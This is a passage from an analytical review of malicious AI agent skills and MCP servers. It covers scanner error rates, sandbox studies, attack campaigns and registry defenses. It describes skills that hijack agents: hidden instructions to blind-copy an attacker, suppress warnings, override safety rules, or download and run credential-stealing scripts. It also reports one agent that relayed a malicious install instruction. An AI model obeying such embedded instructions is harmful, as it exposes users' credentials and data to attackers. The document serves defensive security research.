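The 0.52% is a share of cases that two scanners had already flagged. The paper's abstract omits that denominator and gives the figure soon after the total of 238,180 skills. If the same rate applied to all 8,153 flagged combinations, about 42 would remain. This isn't an estimate of how many skills are malicious, because it excludes everything that only one scanner flagged or that neither did.

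The definition of "suspicious" may also be too narrow. The 15 cases are skills that match their repository's code when the repository looks suspicious. A malicious skill slipped into an honest project might not match the code and so fall outside the definition. Another 121 combinations (4.2%) received a low overall score, meaning the repository did little to explain the skill or was immature. Holzbauer and colleagues don't count these as suspicious on that basis alone.

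An attacker who controls a repository can write a README that makes a malicious skill look normal, or put harmful code in a file the model doesn't read. Leaving out ClawHub also matters, because the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources came from ClawHub accounts.

For the manual check, two researchers randomly chose 20 repositories from the flagged set and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign. That result is compatible with a true malicious rate of up to about 15%. A sample this small was also unlikely to include any of the 15 suspicious cases, so it can't show whether those were malicious. The study gives good reason to think that most of the alerts were false, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 0.52%.

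### Attacks that scanners miss

Scanners can also miss most of the attacks they are meant to find. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 120 malicious servers and tested them with mcp-scan, which detected four.

Scanners disagree partly because mcp-scan reads tool descriptions, while Zhao and colleagues identify twelve places where an attacker can put harmful content, including a server's startup code and configuration instructions. A server with an ordinary description could still steal files as soon as it starts.

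mcp-scan flagged 5.5% of the ordinary servers that Hasan and colleagues scanned and 3.3% of these purpose-built attacks. The samples are small and the versions of mcp-scan may differ, but these results give no reason to think that the servers it flags are more likely to be malicious than the ones it doesn't.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) found the same problem with Cisco's scanner for MCP servers. Running offline with its built-in text patterns, the scanner flagged 15.9% of tampered cases and 16.3% of untampered ones, so tampering did not make an alert more likely. It missed reworded instructions and changes made only to the code.

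### The same scanner in different tests

Cisco also makes the skill scanner that Holzbauer and colleagues used. Three benchmarks, which are test sets with known answers, give very different pictures of it:

| Benchmark | Scanner setting | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) | Without a language model | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a language model | 85% | 67% |
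| Guo and colleagues | Without a language model | 36% | 10% |
| Guo and colleagues | With a language model | 93% | 37% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) | Local behavioral analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Some of the variation comes from the threshold for counting a detection. *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted a single alert as a detection when the scanner ran without a language model. This low threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless skills. The choice of language model can matter just as much. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), skill-scanner detected 93% of the malicious skills in one dataset with DeepSeek-V4 and 39% with GPT-5.4. On another dataset, it detected at least 98% with either model.

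A scanner's detection rate also depends on which attacks are in the test. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated with a language model and confirmed in a sandbox. VirusTotal detected 22% of the full set but 88% of the 703 real-world skills. Most of the real ones delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal detects that kind of attack well, but it flagged only 3 of the 33 real skills that mainly stole credentials.

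The results on real-world skills show how a scanner would have performed against attacks that people had already found, while those on generated skills cover attacks that may become more common or that nobody has noticed yet. Neither set can show how many undiscovered attacks a registry contains.

Benchmarks also contain mistakes. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* found no identifiable malicious payload in six skills labeled malicious. Those six accounted for 65 apparent misses across the scanner configurations it tested.

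### When malicious tools are rare

A scanner can do well on a benchmark and still be wrong about nearly every skill it flags in a registry. Benchmarks often contain about as many malicious skills as benign ones, but malicious skills are rare in a real registry, so even a small error rate on benign skills produces many false alarms.

Suppose that 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed by running suspicious ones. Let *p* be this share, known as the prevalence. Let *s* be the scanner's sensitivity, the share of malicious skills it flags, and *c* its specificity, the share of benign skills it leaves unflagged. The share of alerts that are correct is then:

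Correct alerts = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*))

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, a scan of 100,000 skills works out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Benign | 9,984 | 89,856 | 99,840 |
| Total | 10,128 | 89,872 | 100,000 |

Only 144 of the 10,128 alerts are correct, or 1.4%. The result depends heavily on prevalence:

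| Share of skills that are malicious | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 0.16% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |

By contrast, the share of skills flagged barely depends on prevalence when malicious skills are this rare. This scanner would flag 10.1% of skills at a prevalence of 0.16%, and 10% if none were malicious. A tenfold increase in malicious skills, to 1.6%, would raise the flagged share only to 11.3%, so a headline rate from such a scanner mostly measures its false alarms.

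The same formula can be applied to the scanners that Guo and colleagues tested, whose benchmark was about half malicious:

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged | Correct alerts in the benchmark | Correct alerts at 0.16% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% | 0.4% |
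| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 0.9% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 26% |

VirusTotal's 26% is almost certainly too high, because the benign skills in the benchmark were popular ClawHub skills that had passed the registry's security screening, which includes VirusTotal. Across the whole registry, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills (nearly 8%), of which only 150 (2.9%) had a malicious verdict.

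At a prevalence of 0.16%, a scanner with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.86% for half of its alerts to be correct. It could wrongly flag only about one benign skill in 700.

These calculations apply to malicious tools. Broader problems are more common, so alerts about them are more often correct. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers found a problem that deserved review in 38% of the skills they labeled, which helps explain why they agreed with two-thirds of the language-model scanner's alerts.

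An alert that is usually wrong can still help reviewers decide where to look. In the 90% example, a flagged skill is about nine times as likely to be malicious as a skill picked at random (1.4% versus 0.16%), and reviewers would find 90% of the malicious skills by checking only the flagged tenth of the registry. But blocking every flagged skill would remove about 69 benign skills for each malicious one.

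Requiring several scanners to agree would reduce false alarms if their mistakes were unrelated. With three such scanners, each 90% accurate, about 54% of unanimous alerts would be correct, and all three would flag 73% of the malicious skills. This works only if all three can detect the same attacks, and ClawHub's scanners mostly can't. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, so requiring all three to agree would miss at least 192 of them. Of the 468 skills that all three scanners flagged, at most 14, or 3%, had a malicious verdict.

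## Running suspicious skills to confirm malice

In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (also titled *Do Not Mention This to the User*), Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolation to get stronger evidence than a scanner alert. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the 98,380 skills they had collected. Other figures in the paper could imply a rate of about 4%, but they conflict with what it reports elsewhere.

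### From 98,380 skills to 157

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues crawled two community registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. Their total adds 25,187 skills from the first to 73,193 from the second, so a skill listed on both may count twice. They then narrowed the collection in three steps:

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Crawl of both registries | 98,380 |
| Text patterns or a language model flag the skill | 4,287 |
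| The skill does something suspicious when run | 762 |
| Two reviewers confirm malice | 157 |

The first step searched for 14 patterns, such as code that reads an API key from the computer's settings or a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, also checked each skill's instructions for hidden text, attempts to override the user, and pressure on the agent to act unsafely.

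The researchers then ran every flagged skill three to five times in a sandbox baited with fake credentials. They varied the inputs, using a language model to write some that covered typical, unusual and hostile uses. A skill went on to manual review if it sent the fake credentials to an outside address, contacted a domain missing from its documentation, unpacked hidden code or unexpectedly used administrator rights.

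Two of the researchers independently reviewed the logs and code of the 762 skills that met this test. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. Most of the other 605 were benign tools with a good reason to handle sensitive things, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defenses.

The registries removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days of the researchers' report and the other ten later. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. However, the maintainers were responding to the researchers' evidence, and a cautious maintainer might remove a skill without being sure it was malicious.

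The paper also reports that 99.6% of the method's positive verdicts were correct in a test on 300 skills. That test was too easy, because its malicious skills came from the 157 already confirmed and its benign skills came from those that the first step had not flagged. The method can't confirm a skill that its first step doesn't flag, so false alarms were unlikely.

### What the malicious skills do

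Liu and colleagues labeled 632 flaws in the 157 skills, an average of four each. The paper calls them vulnerabilities, although most are deliberate attack techniques and not coding mistakes. These were the five most common:

| Technique | Flaws | Skills that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running code from the internet | 159 | 118 (75%) |
| Manipulating the agent's behavior, for example to suppress warnings | 119 | 100 (64%) |
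| Collecting passwords, keys or other credentials | 112 | 101 (64%) |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 79 (50%) |
| Overriding the agent's instructions or safety rules | 39 | 24 (15%) |

Malicious installers were also common in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), where they made up 34 of 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless purpose.

In Liu and colleagues' data, 532 of the 632 flaws (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, the instruction file, and only 8.5% were in scripts, so a scanner that reads only scripts would miss most of them. Even so, most of the attacks may not rely on persuading the model with prose, because the paper classifies only 209 of the 632 flaws as instruction-level. At least 323 of the flaws in SKILL.md must therefore be of other types, such as a command to download and run a script.

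Some attacks consist of plain instructions. One email skill instructs the agent to blind-copy the attacker on every message without telling the user. A Slack skill forbids the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. Another skill, Plan Refine, routes all requests for Anthropic's Claude models through the attacker's server, which could then record every prompt and document the user sends.

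Most of the malicious skills (115, or 73%) did something that readers couldn't have inferred from the documentation. Nearly half of these hidden features were connections to undisclosed network addresses. Disguised code was much rarer, appearing in 15 skills. The researchers classified an attack as basic only if it had no hidden features and as advanced only if it had some, so the abstract's finding that hidden features appear in none of the basic attacks and all of the advanced ones follows from the definitions.

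### One publisher behind more than half the cases

One actor, which the paper calls `smp_170`, published 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each skill impersonated a different brand. Guo and colleagues, who examined the same dataset, give Spotify, DocuSign and LinkedIn as examples. The skills shared a template with 26 identical lines, including an assurance that the user's credentials would never leave the computer, but their installation instructions downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server.

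One actor's 85 skills are so similar that a single judgment about their template determines more than half of the study's confirmed total. These skills also account for the difference between the two registries. The confirmed rate was 0.19% on SkillsMP and 0.08% on skills.rest, but all 85 came from SkillsMP, and without them its rate would be 0.07%.

### Two attack strategies

Liu and colleagues sort most of the malicious skills into two groups. Those they call Data Thieves run code from the internet, usually to steal credentials. Those they call Agent Hijackers override the agent's instructions to gain control of it. Few skills do both:

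| | Overrides instructions | Doesn't override instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code from the internet | 8 | 110 |
| Doesn't run code from the internet | 16 | 23 |

An odds ratio measures how strongly two features go together, with 1 meaning no association. Among skills that run outside code, the odds of also overriding instructions are 8 to 110, or 0.07. Among the rest, the odds are 16 to 23, or 0.70. Dividing 0.07 by 0.70 gives an odds ratio of about 0.1 (the paper reports 0.11), so the two techniques appear together much less often than we would expect by chance.

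Most of this pattern comes from the brand impersonator. At least 83 of its 85 skills run code from the internet, and their shared template can't include an instruction override, because only 24 of all 157 skills have one. Without these 85 skills, the odds ratio rises to roughly 0.4, and with only 72 skills left, chance could explain a ratio that far from 1.

The groups overlap more if we count milder kinds of manipulation. Of the 118 skills that run external code, 79 (67%) also manipulate the agent's behavior, for example by discouraging it from asking permission, as do 54% of the other 39 skills. Credential theft and full control of the agent may be separate goals, but many skills that steal credentials also manipulate the agent.

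In the paper's counts, 57% of the skills that collect credentials also send data out, compared with 38% of the others, which makes them about 1.5 times as likely to do so. The paper describes them as 2.3 times more likely, which treats its odds ratio of 2.31 as a ratio of probabilities.

### Research demonstrations in the data

At least one of the 157 skills, "Full Upload Injected PPTX", was probably a research demonstration. It is a near-copy of a legitimate skill for editing PowerPoint files, with three added lines that instruct the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploads the user's file to an outside server.

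*Skill-Inject* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents through skill files, contains almost the same attack, with the same script name. A GitHub repository called promptinject-agent-skills also has a PowerPoint example, and a warning that its contents are for security research only. Even so, agent-skills.cc's *aisa group promptinject agent skills* (2026) lists the repository with installation instructions, in an entry dated January 10, the same month as Liu and colleagues' crawl.

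A demonstration can still upload a user's files if someone installs it, but its author didn't build it to attack users. Nobody has reported how many of the 157 are demonstrations. The brand impersonator's 85 skills look more like a real campaign, so any demonstrations are probably mostly among the other 72.

### How many malicious skills the study missed

Each run was limited to 60 seconds, so the tests could have missed delayed attacks. To estimate how many attacks they had missed, Liu and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 skills that were flagged but not confirmed. They classified 93.2% as having dormant triggers, meaning harmful code that runs only under certain conditions, such as after 24 hours or on a company's production server. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work.

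Applying these shares to all 4,130 skills gives a wide range of possible rates:

| What counts as malicious | Skills | Share of 98,380 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed skills, with the brand impersonator's 85 counted as one | 73 | 0.07% |
| All confirmed skills | 157 | 0.16% |
| Confirmed skills and missed multi-session attacks | About 235 | 0.24% |
| All of these and every skill with a dormant trigger | About 4,080 | 4.2% |

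The 4.2% rate is hard to believe because it would mean that about 95% of the skills flagged in the first step were malicious. Some of the patterns in that step match ordinary code, such as any command that uses administrator rights. The researchers ran the flagged skills because they didn't think such patterns could distinguish malicious behavior from normal use.

The rate also conflicts with the paper's criticism of Cisco's scanner. Liu and colleagues calculate that at most 1.1% of the skills the scanner flagged were malicious, by treating every skill outside the 157 as harmless. If about 4,080 skills were malicious, up to nearly 29% of the flagged skills could be.

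The paper's statements about benign tools are also hard to reconcile. Most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but weren't confirmed as malicious were benign, so there were at least 303 benign skills in that group. But if 4.9% of all 4,130 unconfirmed skills were legitimate tools, there were only about 200 in total. Sampling error could just about explain the difference, but only if almost none of the 3,525 skills that did nothing suspicious in the sandbox were benign tools.

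The most likely explanation is that the reviewers applied the "dormant" label too broadly. A normal deployment script may also run only on a production server or with administrator rights. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues say that the number of dormant threats is unknown and that they can't confirm these skills are malicious without longer monitoring. The 4.2% figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the flagged skills could contribute than as an estimate of how many are malicious.

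The true figure for the registries could be higher, because the first step may have missed attacks among the 94,093 skills it didn't flag. The researchers examined 150 of these while assembling their test set, after replacing 12 they disagreed on. Even if a random sample of 150 contained no malicious skills, the true rate could be as high as 2%, or about 1,900 of the unflagged skills.

### Higher rates on ClawHub

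In a technical report for Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a registry that Liu and colleagues didn't study. They manually reviewed flagged skills and confirmed at least 76 as malicious, but didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Those 76 are 1.9% of the skills scanned, about 12 times the rate in Liu and colleagues' study.

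Part of the difference may come from how the registries get their skills. Attackers can upload skills directly to ClawHub and reach OpenClaw users. SkillsMP and skills.rest gather skills from across GitHub, probably including many that developers wrote for their own use, which lower the malicious share. Snyk also used a historical copy of ClawHub that included skills the registry had since removed, so it found more malicious skills than a crawl of the live site would have. By February 5, only 8 of the 76 malicious skills were still available.

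The way researchers count copies also affects the rate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted each combination of author and skill name once, however many versions it had, so a skill that an attacker republished under a new name was counted again. One party had created more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. If 40 of these are among the 76, leaving them out would reduce the rate to about 0.9%.

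Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi Research that reached a much higher figure for the same registry, finding 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12%. Snyk's unfinished review probably explains some of the difference. The two reports may also have defined malice differently. Snyk's 76 include two skills that it says take no malicious action themselves, although they tried to override the agent's safety rules and added hidden characters to its messages.

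### A later study that ran skills

For *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhao team that built malicious MCP servers) collected 66,157 ClawHub skills on April 20, 2026. Their program converts a skill's written instructions into simple operations, such as "read this file" or "send this data", and links them to the operations in the skill's scripts. It can then follow a private key from the instruction that reads it to the script that sends it out.

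The program flagged 2,473 skills, and the researchers tested all of them in a sandbox. An agent loaded each skill and received an ordinary request designed to lead it to the suspicious step. For example, if a skill seemed to steal login keys, the agent might receive a routine task involving a private code repository. Each run had its own fake credentials, so if one appeared in outgoing traffic, the researchers knew which skill had taken it.

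The researchers considered a suspicion confirmed if the predicted harm occurred during these tests, and refuted only if the suspicious step ran under full monitoring without causing that harm. If the agent refused the task, the test timed out or the step never ran, they considered the result inconclusive. This avoids treating a run without harm as proof that a skill is safe. After reviewing the sandbox results alongside the code, they confirmed 627 skills as malicious, or 0.95% of the registry.

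Two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 (88%). The 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public registries and sharing platforms also came mostly from two accounts, so both studies may have largely counted the same campaign. Without the most prolific publishers, the rates become much lower:

| Study | Registry | Confirmed | Rate | Rate without the largest publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
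| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | 0.07% (one actor removed) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | About 0.9% (one party removed, if 40 of its skills are among the 76) |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub | 627 of 66,157 | 0.95% | 0.11% (two publishers removed) |

The more useful rate depends on the question. Someone choosing skills at random could pick any of an attacker's copies, so each copy adds to the risk. For estimating how many people are attacking the ecosystem, 85 skills from one template are closer to a single case. The rates also change quickly when a registry removes skills. By July 15, ClawHub had removed every malicious skill from the two dominant publishers, and only 23 of the 627 could still be found in its records.

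Zhao and colleagues also used 117 malicious and 117 benign skills to test the detection program that Liu and colleagues had released. Averaged over five language models, it found only 36% of the malicious skills, and about a third of its alerts were false alarms. Liu and colleagues' study may therefore have missed many attacks before it ran any skills. But some of the 117 malicious skills came from the set Liu and colleagues had confirmed, so the released program may not reproduce their full procedure.

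### What a better sandbox could show

Newer testing programs are designed to trigger behavior that a short run would miss. *SkillSentry* (2026) builds a decoy environment suited to each skill, with fake services, private files and credentials that the skill has no permission to use. It then runs the same task with and without the skill. It reports a harmful action only if the action occurs only when the skill is present and goes beyond the skill's stated purpose. This helps separate the skill's behavior from the agent's own mistakes.

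*The Devil Wears Markdown* measured how much running a skill improves detection, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more malicious skills and raises fewer false alarms. A language model that only read the skills scored 0.70. Adding evidence from running the skills in a sandbox raised the score to 0.85, and adding static analysis as well raised it to 0.89. The sandbox blocked dangerous actions but recorded what the skill had instructed the agent to do.

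The combined program found 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones. At those rates, if 0.16% of skills were malicious, only about 1.6% of its alerts would be correct.

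## Incidents and vetting tests: how far harmful tools spread

Running a skill in a sandbox shows what it would do to its users, but not how many people use it. The 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious could have reached thousands of people or almost nobody. Investigations of live attack campaigns give a better idea of reach, because some include download counts or traces of stolen money. They report as many as 14 million downloads, but there is little evidence of actual victims.

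### The early 2026 wave on ClawHub

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub in bulk. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 between January 27 and 29 and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. The attackers disguised the skills as cryptocurrency trading tools and tricked users into running commands that stole passwords and crypto wallet keys. According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, they only had to register as ClawHub developers to upload the skills.

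The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at about the same time and found 341 malicious ones, the source of the 12% rate that Koc and colleagues cite. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills had professional-looking documentation with instructions to install a fake prerequisite, which was malware. About a third posed as cryptocurrency tools, and 29 had names resembling "clawhub" itself. The six skills outside the campaign included a weather tool that stole the agent's stored credentials.

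The OpenSourceMalware and Koi counts overlap because both traced skills to the same server, so adding the totals would count many skills twice. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reports a third count of more than 230 malicious skills over nearly the same days.

By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills and reported that ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, which puts the malicious share below 8%. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats Cisco's statement that the campaign's 800-odd skills made up roughly 20% of the registry. That share would fit a registry of about 4,000 skills, close to the number Snyk scanned in early February, so the 20% may combine a newer count of malicious skills with an older count of all skills.

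There is little information on how many people installed the harmful skills. Techlomedia's *Over 1,100 Malicious Skills Found on OpenClaw Marketplace* reports that one publisher's harmful skills, of which there were at least 314, had nearly 7,000 downloads, or about 22 each. The article also wrongly credits Snyk with Koi's finding of 341 malicious skills, so its figures need checking.

### Cloned skills that changed later

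In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a campaign with far larger install counts. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, on July 2 an attacker created a GitHub organization with a name similar to Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The attacker copied Paperclip's code there, including its skills. Skills.sh began recording installs on July 5, when the copied skills were still identical to the originals.

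On July 11, the attacker added setup instructions for agents to download and run a program for stealing credentials. The program searched more than 100 locations for login keys, cloud passwords and similar secrets. The skills were trending on Skills.sh that day and again later in the month. When Skills.sh and GitHub removed the skills on August 2, the install counters showed a combined total of more than 1.7 million.

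Zenity warns that the 1.7 million installs aren't unique users. Many also seem to have been installs of all six skills at once. On July 11 the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Several individual counters later approached 300,000. If each installation of the set added one to all six counters, the 1.7 million installs would represent a little under 300,000 installations of the set, some of them repeats.

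Not every installation would have led to theft either, because the main skill files described legitimate tasks and the harmful command was in a separate document that the agent opened only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. In its own tests, Zenity saw the attacker's server deliver the credential-stealing program, but it doesn't know how many people the campaign affected. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* nevertheless put "victims" and 1.7 million downloads in the same headline.

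### Fake projects on GitHub

Other campaigns spread malware through fake GitHub projects, some of which then appeared in registries. Island's *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) describes about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. Their download links led to a Windows program that installed StealC, which steals passwords and active login sessions. Straiker had earlier found a fake MCP server for the Oura health ring that spread the same malware.

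Island found more than 600 listings for the fake skills and servers in registries including Glama, LobeHub, mcp.so and MCP Market. It couldn't determine whether the attackers had submitted them or the registries had indexed them automatically. Some registries reproduced the project's README, so the malicious download link appeared on their pages.

The 14 million downloads cover the wider operation, which also imitated ordinary software. Island measured them in about 200 repositories, and its examples are a web-page parser, a résumé reader and an image generator. Island doesn't report downloads separately for the skills and MCP servers.

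Agents sometimes found these projects without being given a link. When Island asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious repository. In one test, Claude Code offered a malicious skill as an alternative to a legitimate one and passed on its installation instructions, but in other runs it identified the danger and refused. Island doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

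In late November, the security company Apiiro reported another operation, which used fake MCP servers for two cryptocurrency exchanges, Lighter and Aster. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) explains that the malware ran as soon as an agent started the server, before the agent called any tool. A prompt to approve a tool call would therefore have appeared too late. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) counts 36 live repositories in the whole operation.

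The attackers had faked much of the projects' popularity. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like they belonged to a batch of fake accounts. A bot had written more than 99% of the code changes. These signals were enough to put one of the operation's repositories first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make.

Attackers can also compromise a genuine project, in which case checking the publisher's name does not protect users. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that an OpenClaw plugin from MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents, began installing programs that stole developers' secrets.

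Most of the investigators work for companies that sell security products and so have an interest in making the threat look large. Koi's report ends by promoting its own skill checker, and Island's by promoting its security software. Outsiders can check some of their evidence, because Koi names its original 341 malicious skills and Island published its list of repositories. It is much harder to check how far a campaign spread, because outsiders usually have only a public counter.

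### Tests of registry vetting

Security companies have also submitted their own tools to see whether registries would stop them. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted its test server without review. It names only GitHub's registry as blocking the server, so the outcome at the remaining marketplace is unclear. The result is good evidence that publishing was easy when OX ran its test, but it doesn't show how many people would have installed the server or how soon someone would have reported it.

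The security company AIR says that a harmless skill it planted reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill as safe. AIR counted the agents by having the skill send back the user's email address. This is stronger evidence of use than a download count, because an agent had to run the skill to be counted. But nobody has independently confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills.

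There is stronger evidence for the scanners' weakness than for the 26,000 figure. Three weeks before AIR's report, another security company, Trail of Bits, got malicious test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners built into Skills.sh.

### Why download counts are weak evidence of use

A download counter records requests for a file, and many of those requests don't come from new users. A company's build system may install the same tool each time it tests a program. Security scanners and mirrors, which keep copies of whole registries, download packages that their users may never open. One person may also install a tool on several computers or reinstall it after an update.

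Download counts are hard to interpret even when malicious packages are caught quickly. The attacker behind the Paperclip clones also published two malicious packages on PyPI, on July 13 and July 20. Outside researchers caught each within two hours, but PyPI recorded downloads of both until July 26. Zenity doesn't separate those downloads by source, so they could include victims, researchers and automated systems.

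Adding install counts together can inflate the total further. A skills.sh (2026) listing for a skill scanner shows four weekly installs, and four again under each of several agents, including Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Adding up the agents' figures would count the same four installs several times.

People can also fake the numbers, as VPNCentral reported of ClawHub. Attackers have good reason to, since a popular skill ranks higher and looks safer. Some of the 1.7 million installs on Skills.sh could be fake too, although Zenity doesn't report evidence of that.

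Counters can also miss real use. Island notes that thousands of the malicious repositories kept the harmful file in the project itself, where GitHub doesn't publicly count downloads. Skills.sh counts an install only if the user has left usage reporting on. The true number of users could be higher or lower than the counter shows, though for heavily promoted malware the count is probably too high.

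### Evidence of actual victims

The clearest evidence of theft is the money paid to the attackers in the operation that Apiiro investigated. Their malware replaced any cryptocurrency address a user copied with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers. Those addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices, after Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. The first payments arrived in February.

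That isn't a measure of victims' losses, because Apiiro couldn't tell who had sent each payment. The operation also included many repositories besides the two fake MCP servers. Three other wallets were emptied within three minutes of receiving just enough money to cover the transaction fees. Apiiro takes this as a sign that the attackers held the keys, which would fit theft from three victims.

In an earlier case, the publisher of postmark-mcp, a copy of a legitimate MCP server for sending email, added one line that sent him a copy of every message. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package had 1,500 weekly downloads, according to Koi. Anyone who sent email through it would have been a victim, but the download count doesn't show how many people did.

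Ou and colleagues cite a report by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, about a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. Their summary of the report doesn't include the number of victims.

| Campaign | Harmful tools | Reported reach | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, early 2026 (Koi) | 824 skills | Nearly 7,000 downloads for one publisher, according to Techlomedia | No victim count |
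| Paperclip clones, July 2026 (Zenity Labs) | At least six skills | More than 1.7 million installs, with repeats | Credential theft in Zenity's own tests |
| Fake GitHub projects, peak in April 2026 (Island) | More than 800 fake skills and MCP servers | 14 million downloads, mostly not broken down by type | No victim count |
| Fake exchange tools, November 2026 (The Hacker News) | Two MCP servers in a larger operation | Unknown | About $49,900 received by attackers |

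The lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence that there were few. People whose passwords are stolen often don't know which program took them, and a company that finds out may not disclose it. The credential-stealing program in the Paperclip campaign also deleted itself after running, so some victims would have found little trace of it.

### How registries responded

ClawHub first responded to the early 2026 wave by letting users report suspicious skills, a feature Secure Blink dates to February 2–3. It then began scanning uploads with VirusTotal and later added the other scanners and the automated review that Koc and colleagues studied. Zhao and colleagues still found 627 malicious skills in the registry on April 20, after VirusTotal's scans had begun.

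Other defenses check who is publishing a tool. ClawHub tightened its rules on official scopes after Manifold's reports of squatting, and the official MCP Registry requires publishers to prove that they control their names and packages. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), the MCP Registry skipped its ownership check and accepted the entry when it had made too many requests to an outside store of container images. A publisher could therefore link their own registry name to someone else's image. Version 1.7.9 fixed this in May 2026.

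Naming rules would have made it harder to impersonate Paperclip, but they wouldn't have stopped the compromised MemTensor plugin. Code review also has limits for remote servers. OX notes in The Hacker News that the code an operator runs may differ from the code in the public repository.

Removal has had the clearest results of any response. Skills.sh and GitHub took down the Paperclip clones within 12 hours of Zenity's report, and ClawHub had removed most of the malicious skills in both Snyk's and Zhao's studies by the time the researchers checked again. But the clones had been malicious for three weeks before anyone reported them, while researchers spotted each of the same attacker's PyPI packages in under two hours. This suggests that fewer people or programs were watching new uploads to the skill registry, though one attacker is too small a sample for a general comparison. Zenity also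 warns that copies of the harmful instructions may remain on users' machines and in other repositories.

Koi rated 12% of ClawHub skills malicious in early February, and the registry's own review rated 0.3% malicious by the end of May. The difference is not a reliable measure of how well ClawHub's defenses worked, because growth alone could account for most of the drop. If ClawHub had removed none of the 341 skills Koi identified and attackers had added no more, those skills would still have fallen to 0.5% of the 67,453 skills in the later dataset. Koi and the registry also used different methods to identify malicious skills.

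None of the ClawHub studies described here includes a fair before-and-after test of scanning, so its effect on the number of malicious skills that reach users remains unmeasured. Such a test would apply one definition of malice to every upload in the weeks before and after a new defense, including rejected uploads, and record how long each malicious skill stayed available.

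## From prevalence to risk for autonomous agents

A registry can list hundreds of harmful tools that nobody installs, and a single harmful tool can do great damage if it is popular. The rates in the studies above therefore don't give the risk to any particular agent. That risk also depends on the tools the agent has, what its model does with them, and how closely anyone supervises it.

### Five links between a bad tool and harm

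For a bad tool to harm someone through an agent, five things usually have to happen, and the overall risk is the product of their probabilities:

Risk = P(installed) × P(used) × P(model goes along) × P(authority worth abusing) × P(nobody stops it)

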